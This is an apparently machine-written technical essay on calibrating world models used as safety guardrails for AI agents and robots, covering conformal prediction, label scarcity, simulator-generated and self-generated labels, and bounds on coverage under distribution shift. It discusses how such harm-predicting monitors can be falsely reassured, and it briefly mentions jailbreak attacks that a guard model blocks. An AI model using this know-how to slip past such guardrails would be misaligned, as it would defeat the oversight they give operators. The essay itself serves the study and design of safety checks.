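# Calibrating a world model with labels from simulators or from the model itself

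## World models, harm predictions and calibration labels

A world model predicts the consequences of actions. Engineers write some world models by hand, from physical laws or rules, and train others on data. Either kind takes a description of the present situation and a candidate action and returns probabilities for what happens next. In safety work, one of the possible outcomes is harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a learned world model as a distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, a safety cost and events such as termination, given the current state and the action. World models overlap with simulators, which are executable mechanisms that turn one state of an environment into the next. A learned simulator counts as a world model when someone uses it to predict the results of a decision. Not every world model is a simulator,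 since some track only a compressed internal state and provide no environment to run tests in.

Developers use world models in guardrails, components that block an action when its predicted probability of harm is too high. Suppose an AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch, an example from *AI Safety* (2026). The guardrail queries the world model for the probability that deployment causes harm, such as an outage or a loss of customer data, and gets 2%. If the operator has set the limit at 5%, the guardrail allows the deployment. Someone, perhaps the engineer who approves the guardrail or an outside auditor, has to decide whether to trust the 2% estimate. If the true probability is closer to 20%, the guardrail is allowing an action it should block.

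Systems of this kind already exist. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model for agents that operate computers. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, built a world model for robot arms. At each control step, their system considers 8 or 16 candidate movements, predicts up to two seconds ahead, and estimates each candidate's probabilities of colliding, getting stuck and failing the task. A separate shield with no learned parts rejects any movement that breaks geometric or mechanical limits, and the learned probabilities only rank the rest. The patch has no such shield, so it has to rely more on the probability.

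### What it means for 2% to be right

A single deployment cannot show whether a predicted 2% risk of an outage is correct, because the prediction is compatible with both an outage and a smooth release. It can only be tested together with many other predictions. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the actions it gives a 2% chance of harm should end in harm, and about 30% of those it gives a 30% chance.

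Checking a world model's harm predictions requires cases that each have a prediction and a label. The label is the recorded outcome to compare with the prediction, such as "harm occurred". A calibration set consists of labelled cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses to check or adjust the model. Training cases are unsuitable because a model can fit them closely and still be wrong about new ones.

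Calibration also requires many outcomes. If 100 actions are each predicted to have a 2% chance of causing harm, the expected number of harms is two. But if the true rate were 5%, two or fewer harms would still occur about 12% of the time, so a hundred labels barely distinguish an accurate 2% estimate from one that understates the risk by more than half.

Calibration also means adjusting a model so that its predicted probabilities agree more closely with how often the outcomes occur. Temperature scaling is a common adjustment that takes little compute. It divides the model's raw score by a single constant, chosen on the calibration set, before converting the score to a probability. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking of actions.

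A model can rank cases by risk well and still be poorly calibrated. Zhong and colleagues trained their collision predictor with and without a term that penalises miscalibration. The chance that a random collision case got a higher predicted risk than a random safe one was almost the same, at 0.88 with the term and 0.87 without. But the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of cases with similar predictions, was 0.04 with the term and 0.14 without. An average gap of 14 percentage points is too large for a guardrail to enforce a 5% limit reliably. A perfectly calibrated model can also fail to rank cases. If 2% of all patches cause harm, a model that predicts 2% for every patch is perfectly calibrated but gives the guardrail no reason to block one patch rather than another.

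### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the model's output into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, but it does not correct the 2%. The user picks a miscoverage level, α, which is the share of misses they will accept. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome, so the target coverage is 1 − α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which starts from a trained model and n labelled cases that were not used to train it.

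1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. For a harm predictor, one minus the probability that the model gave to that outcome will do.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using the outcome that actually occurred.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
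4. For a new case, score every possible outcome and include in the prediction set each one that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the calibration set holds 99 past deployments and α is 0.05. The threshold is then the 95th smallest score, say 0.65. For the patch rated at a 2% chance of harm, "no harm" scores 0.02 and enters the prediction set, while "harm" scores 0.98 and stays out. For a patch rated at 40%, "no harm" scores 0.40 and "harm" scores 0.60, so both enter and the prediction set does not rule out harm. A cautious operator would release a patch only when the prediction set excludes harm.

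This works because of how the new case's score, computed with its true outcome, ranks among the n calibration scores. The argument is simplest when no two scores are equal. Then, if nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the order. The chance that it falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score is k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α when k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when that outcome's score is at or below the threshold, so coverage is also at least 1 − α. Without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so a large calibration set brings it very close to the target.

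Formally, "nothing distinguishes the new case" means that reordering the calibration and test cases in any way would not change their joint distribution. This property, called exchangeability, is weaker than independence, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, where each draw affects the next. Exchangeability would normally fail if the threshold were calibrated on patches to a test server and then applied to patches on a live payment system.

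The coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the model is bad or is a neural network that nobody understands. A bad model produces sets so large that they are of little use. The guarantee is attractive for learned world models because it is hard to prove anything about their internals. Since it doesn't rely on the model, it depends entirely on where the calibration cases come from.

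### How many labels a harm guarantee needs

The procedure produces uninformative sets when there are too few calibration labels. With α = 0.05 and 18 labels, step 3 calls for the 19th smallest of 18 scores. No such score exists, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every outcome. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) states that, with n labels, only the trivial set containing all outcomes reaches the target whenever n + 1 is less than 1/α. The minimum is therefore 19 labels at α = 0.05, 99 at α = 0.01 and 999 at α = 0.001.

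Nineteen labels are enough to set a threshold, but not a very dependable one. The 95% guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case, and an operator has only one calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates show that true coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution. With 19 labels and α = 0.05, about one calibration set in seven gives a true coverage below 90%.

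Rare harm causes a worse problem. If 2% of patches cause harm, a prediction set that always contains only "no harm" is right 98% of the time, which exceeds the 95% target, but it misses every harmful patch. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, saw the same effect in plain accuracy when they tested seven models on recorded runs of AI agents. Because most of the recorded actions were safe, some models were fairly accurate overall while catching few of the risky cases.

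The remedy is to require coverage separately for each true outcome, which Bashari and colleagues call label-conditional coverage. The threshold for "harm" then comes only from cases that ended in harm. A guardrail's operator presumably wants this guarantee, but it needs more data because the minimum of 19 now applies to harmful cases alone. At a harm rate of 2%, collecting 19 harmful cases takes about 950 real deployments on average.

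### Why real labels of harm are scarce

Those 19 cases are hard to collect. Harm is rare, so waiting for them is slow, and the wait gets longer as the system improves. Causing harm on purpose costs money when it breaks a robot arm, and is unacceptable when it injures someone or permanently destroys data.

An action can also look safe when the agent takes it but change the environment in a way that causes harm several steps later, which is why Zhao and colleagues study prediction at longer horizons. Labeling such an action too early will wrongly mark it as "no harm". Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' safety predictions got markedly worse as the horizon grew, so the predictions that most need checking are the ones whose labels take longest to obtain.

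Outcome labels are also missing for actions that nobody carries out. An agent may consider ten options and take one. When a guardrail blocks a patch, nobody finds out what the patch would have done. The record therefore lacks the cases with the highest predicted harm, and the remaining labels describe actions the guardrail allowed.

Two prominent AI safety proposals need harm probabilities that are reliable despite all this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes guaranteed safe AI as a combination of a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the AI system meets the specification. The guarantee holds "with respect to the world model", and the paper gives a simple way to extend it to reality. If the world model is wrong with probability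 at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37%, and the proof does not provide a value for ε. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which is built around a non-agentic predictor trained to explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that rejects another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The paper notes that the part that answers questions could in principle learn entirely from synthetic data produced by the system's own world model. A later paper on the same design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), states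 its safety result relative to what the predictor's prior and data imply, and leaves open whether those are enough to recognise the relevant hazards.

Real labels, meaning labels observed in the setting that the guarantee should cover, are so scarce that developers turn to ones generated by a simulator, another learned model or the world model under test. Zhong and colleagues used contact events in a simulator as collision labels for their robots. To get enough failures, they ran a deliberately under-trained policy there, which made about 12% of the cases positive. This is a good way to obtain harmful examples without harming anything. The conformal procedure works the same way on these labels as on real ones and yields the same 95% guarantee, but the guarantee then applies to cases drawn from the simulator. More labels from the same source cannot make up for what the source leaves out. *Rethinking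 World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) states that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that lies outside what a world model represents.

The labels are meant to show where the world model's predictions differ from reality. If the labels come from a model that makes the same mistakes, they will agree with the predictions and the mistakes will go undetected.

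## Tracing where each calibration label comes from

A calibration set usually stores each label as a 0 or a 1, so a collision in a simulator gets the same label as one on a factory floor. Anyone who calibrates a world model, or judges someone else's calibration claim, should therefore start by recording what produced each label.

Making a label takes two steps. First, something produces an outcome, such as the log of what a server did in the hour after a patch. Then a judge decides whether the outcome counts as harm. The judge may be an engineer who reads the log, a rule that calls more than five minutes of downtime an outage, or an AI judge, which is a model that classifies logs, texts or videos. Either step can go wrong on its own. For example, an engineer can mislabel a real outage, or a rule can correctly label an outage that happened only in a simulator. Each label's record therefore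 needs a separate entry for each step, plus a note on how the case got into the calibration set.

### Ordering the sources

The target is the setting where the guarantee should hold. The table orders possible sources of an outcome by their distance from the target, using a robot arm in a factory as an example.

| Source of the outcome | Example of a collision label | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
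| Deployment | The arm's contact sensor on the factory floor | Did a guardrail decide which movements the arm carried out? Did the person who labelled the outcome see the model's prediction? |
| Physical stand-in | The same arm in a laboratory, moving around a dummy | Which of the factory's hazards does the laboratory lack? Did recordings made there also train the model? |
| Physics simulator | A contact event in a physics engine | Did the model train in the same engine? Who set the friction, masses and sensor noise, and on which cases? |
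| Learned simulator | A video model's version of the next few seconds | Did its training recordings also train the world model? Did both start from the same pretrained model? |
| The model under test | A future sampled from the world model | Which part of the label did the model not supply? |

Each row replaces more of reality with assumptions, which become more like the world model's own. The order is only a rough guide to quality. A simulator that engineers have checked against many real collisions may give better labels than a laboratory with the wrong type of floor, and researchers can measure the error rates of learned simulators and AI judges. One calibration set can also mix several sources, so the record should cover individual labels as well as the dataset.

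### Looking for shared mistakes

A label source can share the model's mistakes for several reasons. If a world model for cars and a learned simulator both train on recordings from a city without ice, neither will predict a skid on an icy bridge, so the labels will agree with the model's low risk estimate. Shared physical assumptions, such as treating every floor as dry, have the same effect. If the training data and the labels both rely on the same collision checker code, and it misses thin cables, both will lack those collisions. And if one AI judge labels both the training set and the calibration set, the model learns the judge's errors and then scores well for repeating them.

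A label source can also depend on the cases it labels if it was tuned on them. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) comes close to this. Its method trains a generative model to produce simulator settings that fit a given observation, runs the simulator with settings drawn from that model, and uses the results as calibration cases. The guarantee covers the observation only if it is exchangeable with these generated cases. The method shapes the added noise to make this more plausible, but every calibration case still comes from the fitted model and the simulator. The generated cases therefore will not reveal misspecification, which means that the simulator cannot reproduce the real process at any setting.

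Describing calibration cases as "held out" does not establish where their labels come from, because the cases may come from the same generator as the training cases. For example, in spacecraft pose estimation, which infers a spacecraft's position and orientation from images, reliable labels exist only for synthetic images, according to *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026). *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) therefore calibrates on 1,000 held-out synthetic images before testing on real ones.

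### When the simulator supplies only the score

A method can use a simulator without taking its labels from one. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tunes a warning system so that it misses at most a chosen share of unsafe situations. In the driving experiment, Trajectron++, a learned predictor, forecasts where nearby road users will go. The score is the forecast distance to the nearest one, with more weight on those straight ahead. The labels come from recorded driving in the nuScenes and Lyft datasets, which show where the road users actually went. A situation counts as unsafe if the recorded distance fell below a threshold.

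The procedure compares a new forecast's score only with the scores of the unsafe recordings. It issues an alert unless the new forecast looks safer than about a fraction 1 − ε of them. If the new case is exchangeable with the recordings, the chance of missing an unsafe situation is at most ε + 1/(1+m), where m is the number of unsafe recordings. With ε = 0.05 and 50 unsafe recordings, this bound is about 7%.

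This guarantee applies to real traffic like that in the recordings. As with other conformal guarantees, it holds even with a bad predictor, which only causes more false alarms. Luo and colleagues showed this in a second experiment, on robot grasping, by replacing the predictor's score with random noise. The share of missed failures stayed within the bound, but the system raised an alert in 90% to 95% of the safe cases. However, the driving experiment uses a distance formula to label safety, so "unsafe" means too close and the guarantee does not cover crashes as such.

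The grasping labels come from Dex-Net 4.0, a dataset of attempts to grasp synthetic objects. The network that predicts success trained on other attempts from the same dataset. With ε = 0.05, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Because these results are for synthetic objects, a warehouse that handles real boxes would need its own labels to claim the same guarantee, even though the theorem and the code would not change.

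### Labels from the simulator that trained the model

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, predict from camera images the chance that a system will be safe some steps later. Their calibration labels are complete because they come from the simulator's state. The "missing safety labels" mentioned in the abstract are labels for images that the world model forecasts, which have no physical ground truth. They wanted these labels to train the component that judges whether a forecast image is safe, and worked around the gap by distorting the training images and writing image rules by hand.

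The two test systems, a racing car and a pole balanced on a cart, are simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym. The car is safe while it is on the track, and the pole is safe while it is within six degrees of upright. The simulator supplied both these labels and the training images, so the results are not evidence about a real car. Mao and colleagues sort the cases into bins by predicted chance of being safe and repeatedly draw samples, with replacement, from each bin. For each sample, they measure the gap between the average predicted chance and the share of safe cases, and they use a high quantile of these gaps as the error bound. As they point out, the formal guarantee is relative to the fixed set of binned cases. It covers only another sample from those cases, and drawing more samples adds no new labels.

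The training and test sets were also resampled to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, which helps a model learn from rare failures but changes what a probability means. Suppose 2% of cases are unsafe in practice. A prediction of 50% risk that is correct on the balanced set then corresponds to a risk of only about 2% in use. The warning system of Luo and colleagues avoids this problem because its guarantee applies only to unsafe cases. Deleting safe examples from its calibration data did not noticeably change its performance.

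*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) extends the image-based work with an experiment on Donkey Cars, physical racing cars that steer by camera. A car is safe while it stays in the right lane. People labelled more than 10,000 images in five to ten hours. Both steps of the label therefore changed, because a physical car produced the outcome and a person judged it. After calibration, the expected calibration error on the simulated racing car was below 0.05 for all eight predictor designs at every horizon tested. On the Donkey Car it reached 0.24 at the longest horizon. The tasks, horizons and amounts of data differ, so this does not measure the simulator's error, but it is a reason not to assume that the simulated figure holds for a physical car.

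The same paper is inconsistent about what its bins count. Its definition counts cases in which the "prediction is safe", while its algorithm counts cases that were truly safe. The algorithm agrees with the 2024 version and is presumably what was run. A programmer who followed the definition would compare the model's probabilities with the model's own verdicts, and so would unknowingly take the labels from the last row of the table.

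A model can also supply part of a label by design. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, plan robot movements with a world model that works on compressed images. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and the world model predicts the next latent state. The calibration score is the gap between this prediction and the latent state that the encoder computes from the next image. In the safety experiments, the physics simulator produces the outcome and the model's own encoder converts it into the label. The planner then leaves a margin around its planned path. Their theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the latent states stay within the margin, provided that prediction errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

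The main text describes that calibration set as held out, but according to an appendix, the authors built it from the same expert rollouts (recorded runs of a skilled controller) that trained the models. Both descriptions could be true if they reserved some transitions from each rollout. Even then, errors on the reserved frames would probably be smaller than on a new rollout, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If they reserved nothing, the threshold reflects training error and is likely to be too small. The authors say they used expert rollouts because the transitions resemble those the planner encounters. But the planner chooses its own movements, and the model's errors on them may be larger than on the expert's, even if the planner is confined to familiar latent states.

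The encoder is another source of shared mistakes. If it left out a thin obstacle, images with and without the obstacle would give the same latent state, and the prediction errors would look small. A second set of labels gives some protection. Nath and colleagues place the simulated robot in chosen positions, label each position by a geometric rule, such as whether the gripper is above 9 cm, and train a classifier to recognise violations from the latent state. If the encoder lost the relevant detail, the classifier would classify violations as safe, and the conformal threshold would rise. This works only for the hazards they chose to render. In the rope task, even the geometric rule relies on a model, because it estimates the rope's lowest point from how simulated ropes sag.

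The guarantee in *Pixels to Proofs* is therefore about latent states in a simulator, for movements like those in the expert rollouts. For the rope task, *Pixels to Proofs* sets the miscoverage level at 0.4, so the guarantee there is 60% at best. In the simulated trials, though, the planner obeyed the constraints in all of the reaching and rope trials and in 94% of the cube trials. The hardware trials used two physical arms and a real rope but left out the safety constraints, so they do not test the guarantee.

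### When a model's own samples are real labels

The order in the table assumes the prediction is about the outside world. If the goal is instead to predict how a model or simulator will behave, its samples are real labels, because they come from the process the guarantee should cover.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *ProbGuard*. They estimate the risk that an answer will turn out unsafe from its first few tokens (word fragments). To make each label, they stop the model after a few tokens, let it continue from that point 16 times and take the share of unsafe continuations. A separate guard model then learns to predict this share from the probabilities that the language model gave to its candidate tokens. This labelling method works because a language model can restart from the same point as often as needed, whereas nobody can repeatedly deploy a patch to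 the same live server in the same state.

The continuations are real labels only if the language model is sampled the same way in deployment. Huang and colleagues used one setting for how randomly the model picks its words and cut each continuation at 512 tokens, so the labels miss harm that appears later in a long answer. A new version of the model would need new samples. The labels are also coarse, because 16 continuations can only measure risk in steps of about six percentage points. When the true risk is 2%, all 16 will be safe about 72% of the time, though this noise averages out over many labels.

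Averaging the labels does not remove errors in judging harm. The authors trained an AI judge, CalibEval, to classify the continuations. On a test set with its own safety annotations, CalibEval caught 94.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. If those rates carried over, a true risk of 2% would produce an average label of 7.6%, and a guardrail with a 5% limit would stop an answer that it should allow. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 41% of the safe responses in the same test, so using it as the judge would produce an average label of about 43% for the same 2% risk.

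The reported calibration error, which is as low as 0.007 for one of the language models on that dataset, cannot reveal this bias because the authors measured it against labels from CalibEval. They used a different judge, GPT-5, to test the guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On one set of harmful requests, the guard cut the average success rate of six attacks from 54% to under 1%. That is good evidence that the guard stops harmful answers, but it does not show that a stated risk of 2% is accurate.

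## What a guarantee based on generated labels proves

Suppose a simulator produced all the labels. Let P be the distribution of the model's nonconformity scores in the simulator, and Q their distribution in reality. The conformal procedure still gives a valid guarantee, but its meaning depends on both distributions. The developer sets the threshold τ from n simulated scores. If the next case also comes from the simulator, its score is at or below τ with probability at least 1 − α.

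The theorem guarantees nothing more. When an operator deploys a patch to a live server, the case comes from Q, so the relevant coverage is the probability that a real score is at or below a threshold set on simulated scores.

### How far real coverage can fall

The total variation distance, d_TV(P, Q), is the largest difference in probability that P and Q assign to the same event. It limits how much coverage the operator can lose, as Correia and Louizos (2025) show in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. The argument is short:

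1. Fix a threshold t. "The score is at most t" is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most d_TV(P, Q).
2. The actual threshold τ varies with the simulated cases that the developer happened to draw, but it does not depend on the new case. The limit in step 1 holds for every value of τ, so it also holds on average.
3. Average coverage under P is at least 1 − α. Real coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − d_TV(P, Q).

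*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) had already proved a more general result, which also allows calibration cases to come from different distributions or depend on one another. The proof compares the sequence of scores before and after the new case swaps places with a calibration case. A swap changes two entries, so for independent cases the bound subtracts up to twice the distance.

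Both results use the distance between distributions of scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the cases themselves. If a simulated factory has walls of the wrong colour, its images are easy to tell from real ones, so the distance between the two sets is close to 1. But if the collision model ignores walls, its scores may be distributed almost identically for simulated and real images.

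The argument above only uses events of the form "the score is at most t", so d_TV can be replaced by the largest difference in probability over those events, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives coverage bounds from this distance and notes that it is often much smaller than the total variation distance.

### Why the distance requires real labels

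Computing a real score requires a real outcome, so a log of real patches without outcomes narrows the possible scores only a little. For a patch rated at a 2% chance of harm, the score is either 0.02 or 0.98, depending on whether the patch caused harm, which the log doesn't record.

Correia and Louizos use such logs. They take the lowest and highest possible score for each unlabelled case. The real distribution of scores lies between these two extremes, so they can derive a limit on the coverage gap averaged over all values of α. They acknowledge that this limit may be loose when nothing is known about how reality differs from the calibration data. If a model rates every patch at 2%, for example, the extremes are that no patch causes harm and that every patch does.

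Total variation distance would matter less if the developer had real labels, because they could count how many real scores fall at or below the threshold. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate the distance from samples when the densities are unknown.

Some safety guarantees therefore keep the distance as an unknown term. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) plan movements for a simulated car and a simulated quadcopter with a learned model of their dynamics. For each step, their theorem adds the chosen miscoverage level, twice a weighted average of total variation distances, and a term for straying from the planned path, then sums the results over all steps. If the miscoverage level and the average distance were both 0.01, each step would lower the guaranteed probability of safety by at least three percentage points, so the guarantee for 20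 steps would be at most 40%. The theorem holds for any distances, but someone who wants a number from it has to supply them.

### A worked example

Suppose simulated scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and real scores follow one with mean 2, so the model's errors are typically twice as large in reality. In the simulator, a score exceeds t with probability e^(−t). With α = 0.10 and a large calibration set, solving e^(−t) = 0.10 gives a threshold of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A real score exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2), which is about 0.316 at this threshold. Real coverage is therefore about 68.4%, and misses are about three times as common as the 10% the operator agreed to accept.

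The densities of the simulated and real scores cross at 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. Below that score the simulated density is higher, so the two distributions differ most on the event "the score is at most 1.39". This event has probability 0.75 in the simulator and 0.50 in reality, so the distance is 0.25. The bound is therefore 90% − 25% = 65%, close to the true value of 68.4%. The more general result of Barber and colleagues gives only about 46% here.

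| Target coverage | Threshold from simulated scores | Real coverage | Bound on real coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 68.4% | 65% |
| 95% | 3.00 | 77.6% | 70% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 90.0% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 96.8% | 74.9% |

In this example, the real miss rate is the square root of α. A stricter target therefore reduces misses but raises the ratio of the real miss rate to the stated one. At a target of 99.9%, real misses are about 32 times as common as stated. The bound stays below 75% at every target, because it always subtracts 0.25. More simulations would not help, since even a million simulated cases would only make the estimate of the 2.30 threshold more precise.

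The distance also does not determine whether coverage will be too low or too high. If simulated scores had mean 2 and real scores mean 1, the distance would still be 0.25, but the threshold would be 4.61 and real coverage 99%. Barber and colleagues point out that predicting which will happen requires further assumptions. Sometimes a reasonable assumption is available, as in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, which predicted coverage below the target because its network makes larger errors on real images. It then measured coverage of 80.4% and 66.0% on two sets of real images, against a 90% target.

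### When the model labels its own predictions

A world model can also generate labels by sampling outcomes from its own probabilities. Take all the cases to which the model gives harm probability p. Each of them gets the label "harm" with probability p, so the expected share of harm labels among them is p. In symbols, with p(X) for the model's prediction on case X and Y = 1 for a harm label:

Pr(Y = 1 | p(X) = p) = E[p(X) | p(X) = p] = p

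This calculation does not use the real effects of the actions, so the result holds for an excellent model, a bad one, and one that assigns its probabilities at random.

Suppose a model rates 10,000 actions at a 2% chance of harm each. Labels sampled from the model will include about 200 harms, give or take 14. A reliability diagram, which plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, will show a point almost exactly on the diagonal, where a calibrated model's points lie. If the real harm rate is 8%, carrying out the actions would cause about 800 harms, but the diagram would look the same because it is drawn from the sampled labels.

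Conformal prediction does not reveal the error either. With these labels, about 98% of the calibration scores are 0.02 and the rest are 0.98. At α = 0.05 the threshold is 0.02, so every prediction set contains only "no harm". These sets contain the generated outcome 98% of the time but the real outcome only 92% of the time, below the 95% target.

Self-generated labels are useful for showing how much a calibrated model's results would vary by chance. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, resample outcomes on the assumption that the forecasts are calibrated and draw the resulting range around the diagonal as a consistency band. For the 10,000 actions, a 95% band would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. A real harm rate of 8% would fall far outside it, but plotting that point requires observing real outcomes. Statisticians also use the identity to check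 their software for errors, because a correct algorithm must be calibrated on data simulated from its own model, as Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction* explains.

The identity has a counterpart in Bayesian forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a forecaster who predicts each day's weather from one consistent probability distribution and learns the outcome before the next forecast. He proved that this forecaster must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any subset of days, as long as the forecaster decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. Dawid found this troubling, since real forecasters are rarely so well calibrated and no sensible one would be certain of it.

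*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) added that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on most possible sequences of weather. The proof uses an adversary who makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. The theorem shows that a model's certainty about its own calibration is no evidence that it is calibrated, because a forecaster whom this adversary always proved wrong would also be certain. The theorem is no evidence that any particular world model is miscalibrated, because "most" has a technical, topological meaning here and real weather does not respond to forecasts.

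### Hard labels make the model worse

Sampling at least leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Some developers instead use hard labels, which record whichever outcome has the higher predicted probability. An action gets the label "harm" only if its predicted probability of harm is above 0.5. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes the same conversion in pseudo-labelling, where a classifier's predicted probabilities for unlabelled examples become hard labels for further training. A world model that outputs only its most likely future also produces hard labels, perhaps without the developer noticing.

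All 10,000 actions rated at 2% now get the label "no harm". The observed harm frequency is 0%, so in the calibration check, the model appears to overestimate harm, when it actually underestimates harm by a factor of four. Recalibration then moves every 2% prediction to 0% and a 60% prediction to 100%. A guardrail will let the actions now rated at 0% through at any limit.

Temperature scaling fails in the same way if the developer chooses the constant as usual, by maximising the probability of the recorded labels. The model already gives every labelled outcome a probability above 50%, so more extreme probabilities always fit better. The best constant therefore shrinks towards zero, which moves all predictions towards 0% or 100%.

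### Two worlds with the same simulator

No calibration method that uses only generated labels can avoid these failures. Two worlds could have the same world model, simulator and proposed actions, even if none of the actions causes harm in one world and all of them do in the other. The simulator is a program and runs identically in both, so the calibration data have the same distribution. Any method that uses only these data will produce the same prediction sets, with the same probabilities, in both worlds.

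If coverage must be at least 95% in each world, then at least 95% of the sets must contain "no harm" in the harmless world, and at least 95% must contain "harm" in the harmful world. Since the sets are the same in both worlds, at least 90% of them must contain both outcomes, and those sets give the operator no information. In general, a method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α in both worlds must give an uninformative set with probability at least 1 − 2α.

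Unlabelled real cases do not change this, because the proposed actions are the same in both worlds. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a closely related result for accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A developer who knows the source distribution exactly, labels included, and the distribution of unlabelled target cases still cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without further assumptions that specify how target labels depend on the inputs.

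The choice of assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose half of the patches in a simulator change a database, and that 6% of those cause harm, compared with 2% of the others. A log of real patches, without outcomes, shows that 55% of them change a database. There are two standard ways to extrapolate:

- Covariate shift: each type of patch is as risky in reality as in the simulator, and only the mix of patches differs. The real harm rate is then 4.2%.
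- Label shift: harmful patches are as likely to involve a database as they are in the simulator, and so are harmless ones, but harm itself has become more or less common. The real harm rate is then about 23%.

The log fits both assumptions. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that a method that is right under one must be wrong under the other.

An assumption of this kind can still make the problem solvable. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) assumes label shift and estimates calibration error on the target by reweighting labelled source cases. Applying this method to a simulator means assuming that harmful patches look the same there as in reality, which is false if the simulator leaves out a type of harm. Covariate shift is even harder to justify, because it assumes that the simulator already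 has the right harm rate for every type of patch.

Assumptions can also hold well enough in practice. Garg and colleagues estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from the share of its predictions above a confidence threshold. On standard image and text datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is useful evidence about the kinds of distribution shift in those datasets, but their own theorem implies that the method must fail on other kinds, and nobody can tell from the unlabelled data alone which kind a new deployment involves.

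Some errors can be detected without labels. Suppose an auditor asks a world model, in separate queries, for the probability that each patch causes an outage and the probability that it does not, and the answers average 2% and 95%. The real frequencies must add up to 100%, so the combined error of the two averages is at least three percentage points. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) turns such contradictions into lower bounds on calibration error. In a test of four predictors on two datasets, one of the eight combinations dropped out after a pilot, and the bounds for the other seven ranged from 0.029 to 0.194.

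These checks can show that a model is miscalibrated but never that it is calibrated. A model that answers 2% and 98% passes them whether the real rate is 2% or 8%, so Kato reads a bound of zero as "not refuted". A useful guarantee that holds for any simulator requires some information about reality. Bashari and colleagues, for example, allow synthetic data from any source but rely on a small set of real labels for their worst-case guarantee.

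### Does a better simulator help?

Engineers have good reasons to trust some simulators, and a simulator that matched reality exactly would give the right threshold. Under the bound, coverage approaches its target as the distance shrinks. If outside evidence shows that the distance is at most δ, a developer can allow for it in advance. To get 90% coverage in reality with δ = 0.04, they would run the procedure with α = 0.06. The two-worlds argument only requires that the evidence for δ come from somewhere other than the generated labels.

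*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that engineers can check conventional simulators against real reference data, but not learned ones, which generate futures that nobody has recorded. This contrast seems too sharp, because developers can compare a learned simulator with recordings of real actions, and a physics engine also has to extrapolate beyond its reference data. For both types, the evidence of accuracy is weakest in situations unlike those on record.

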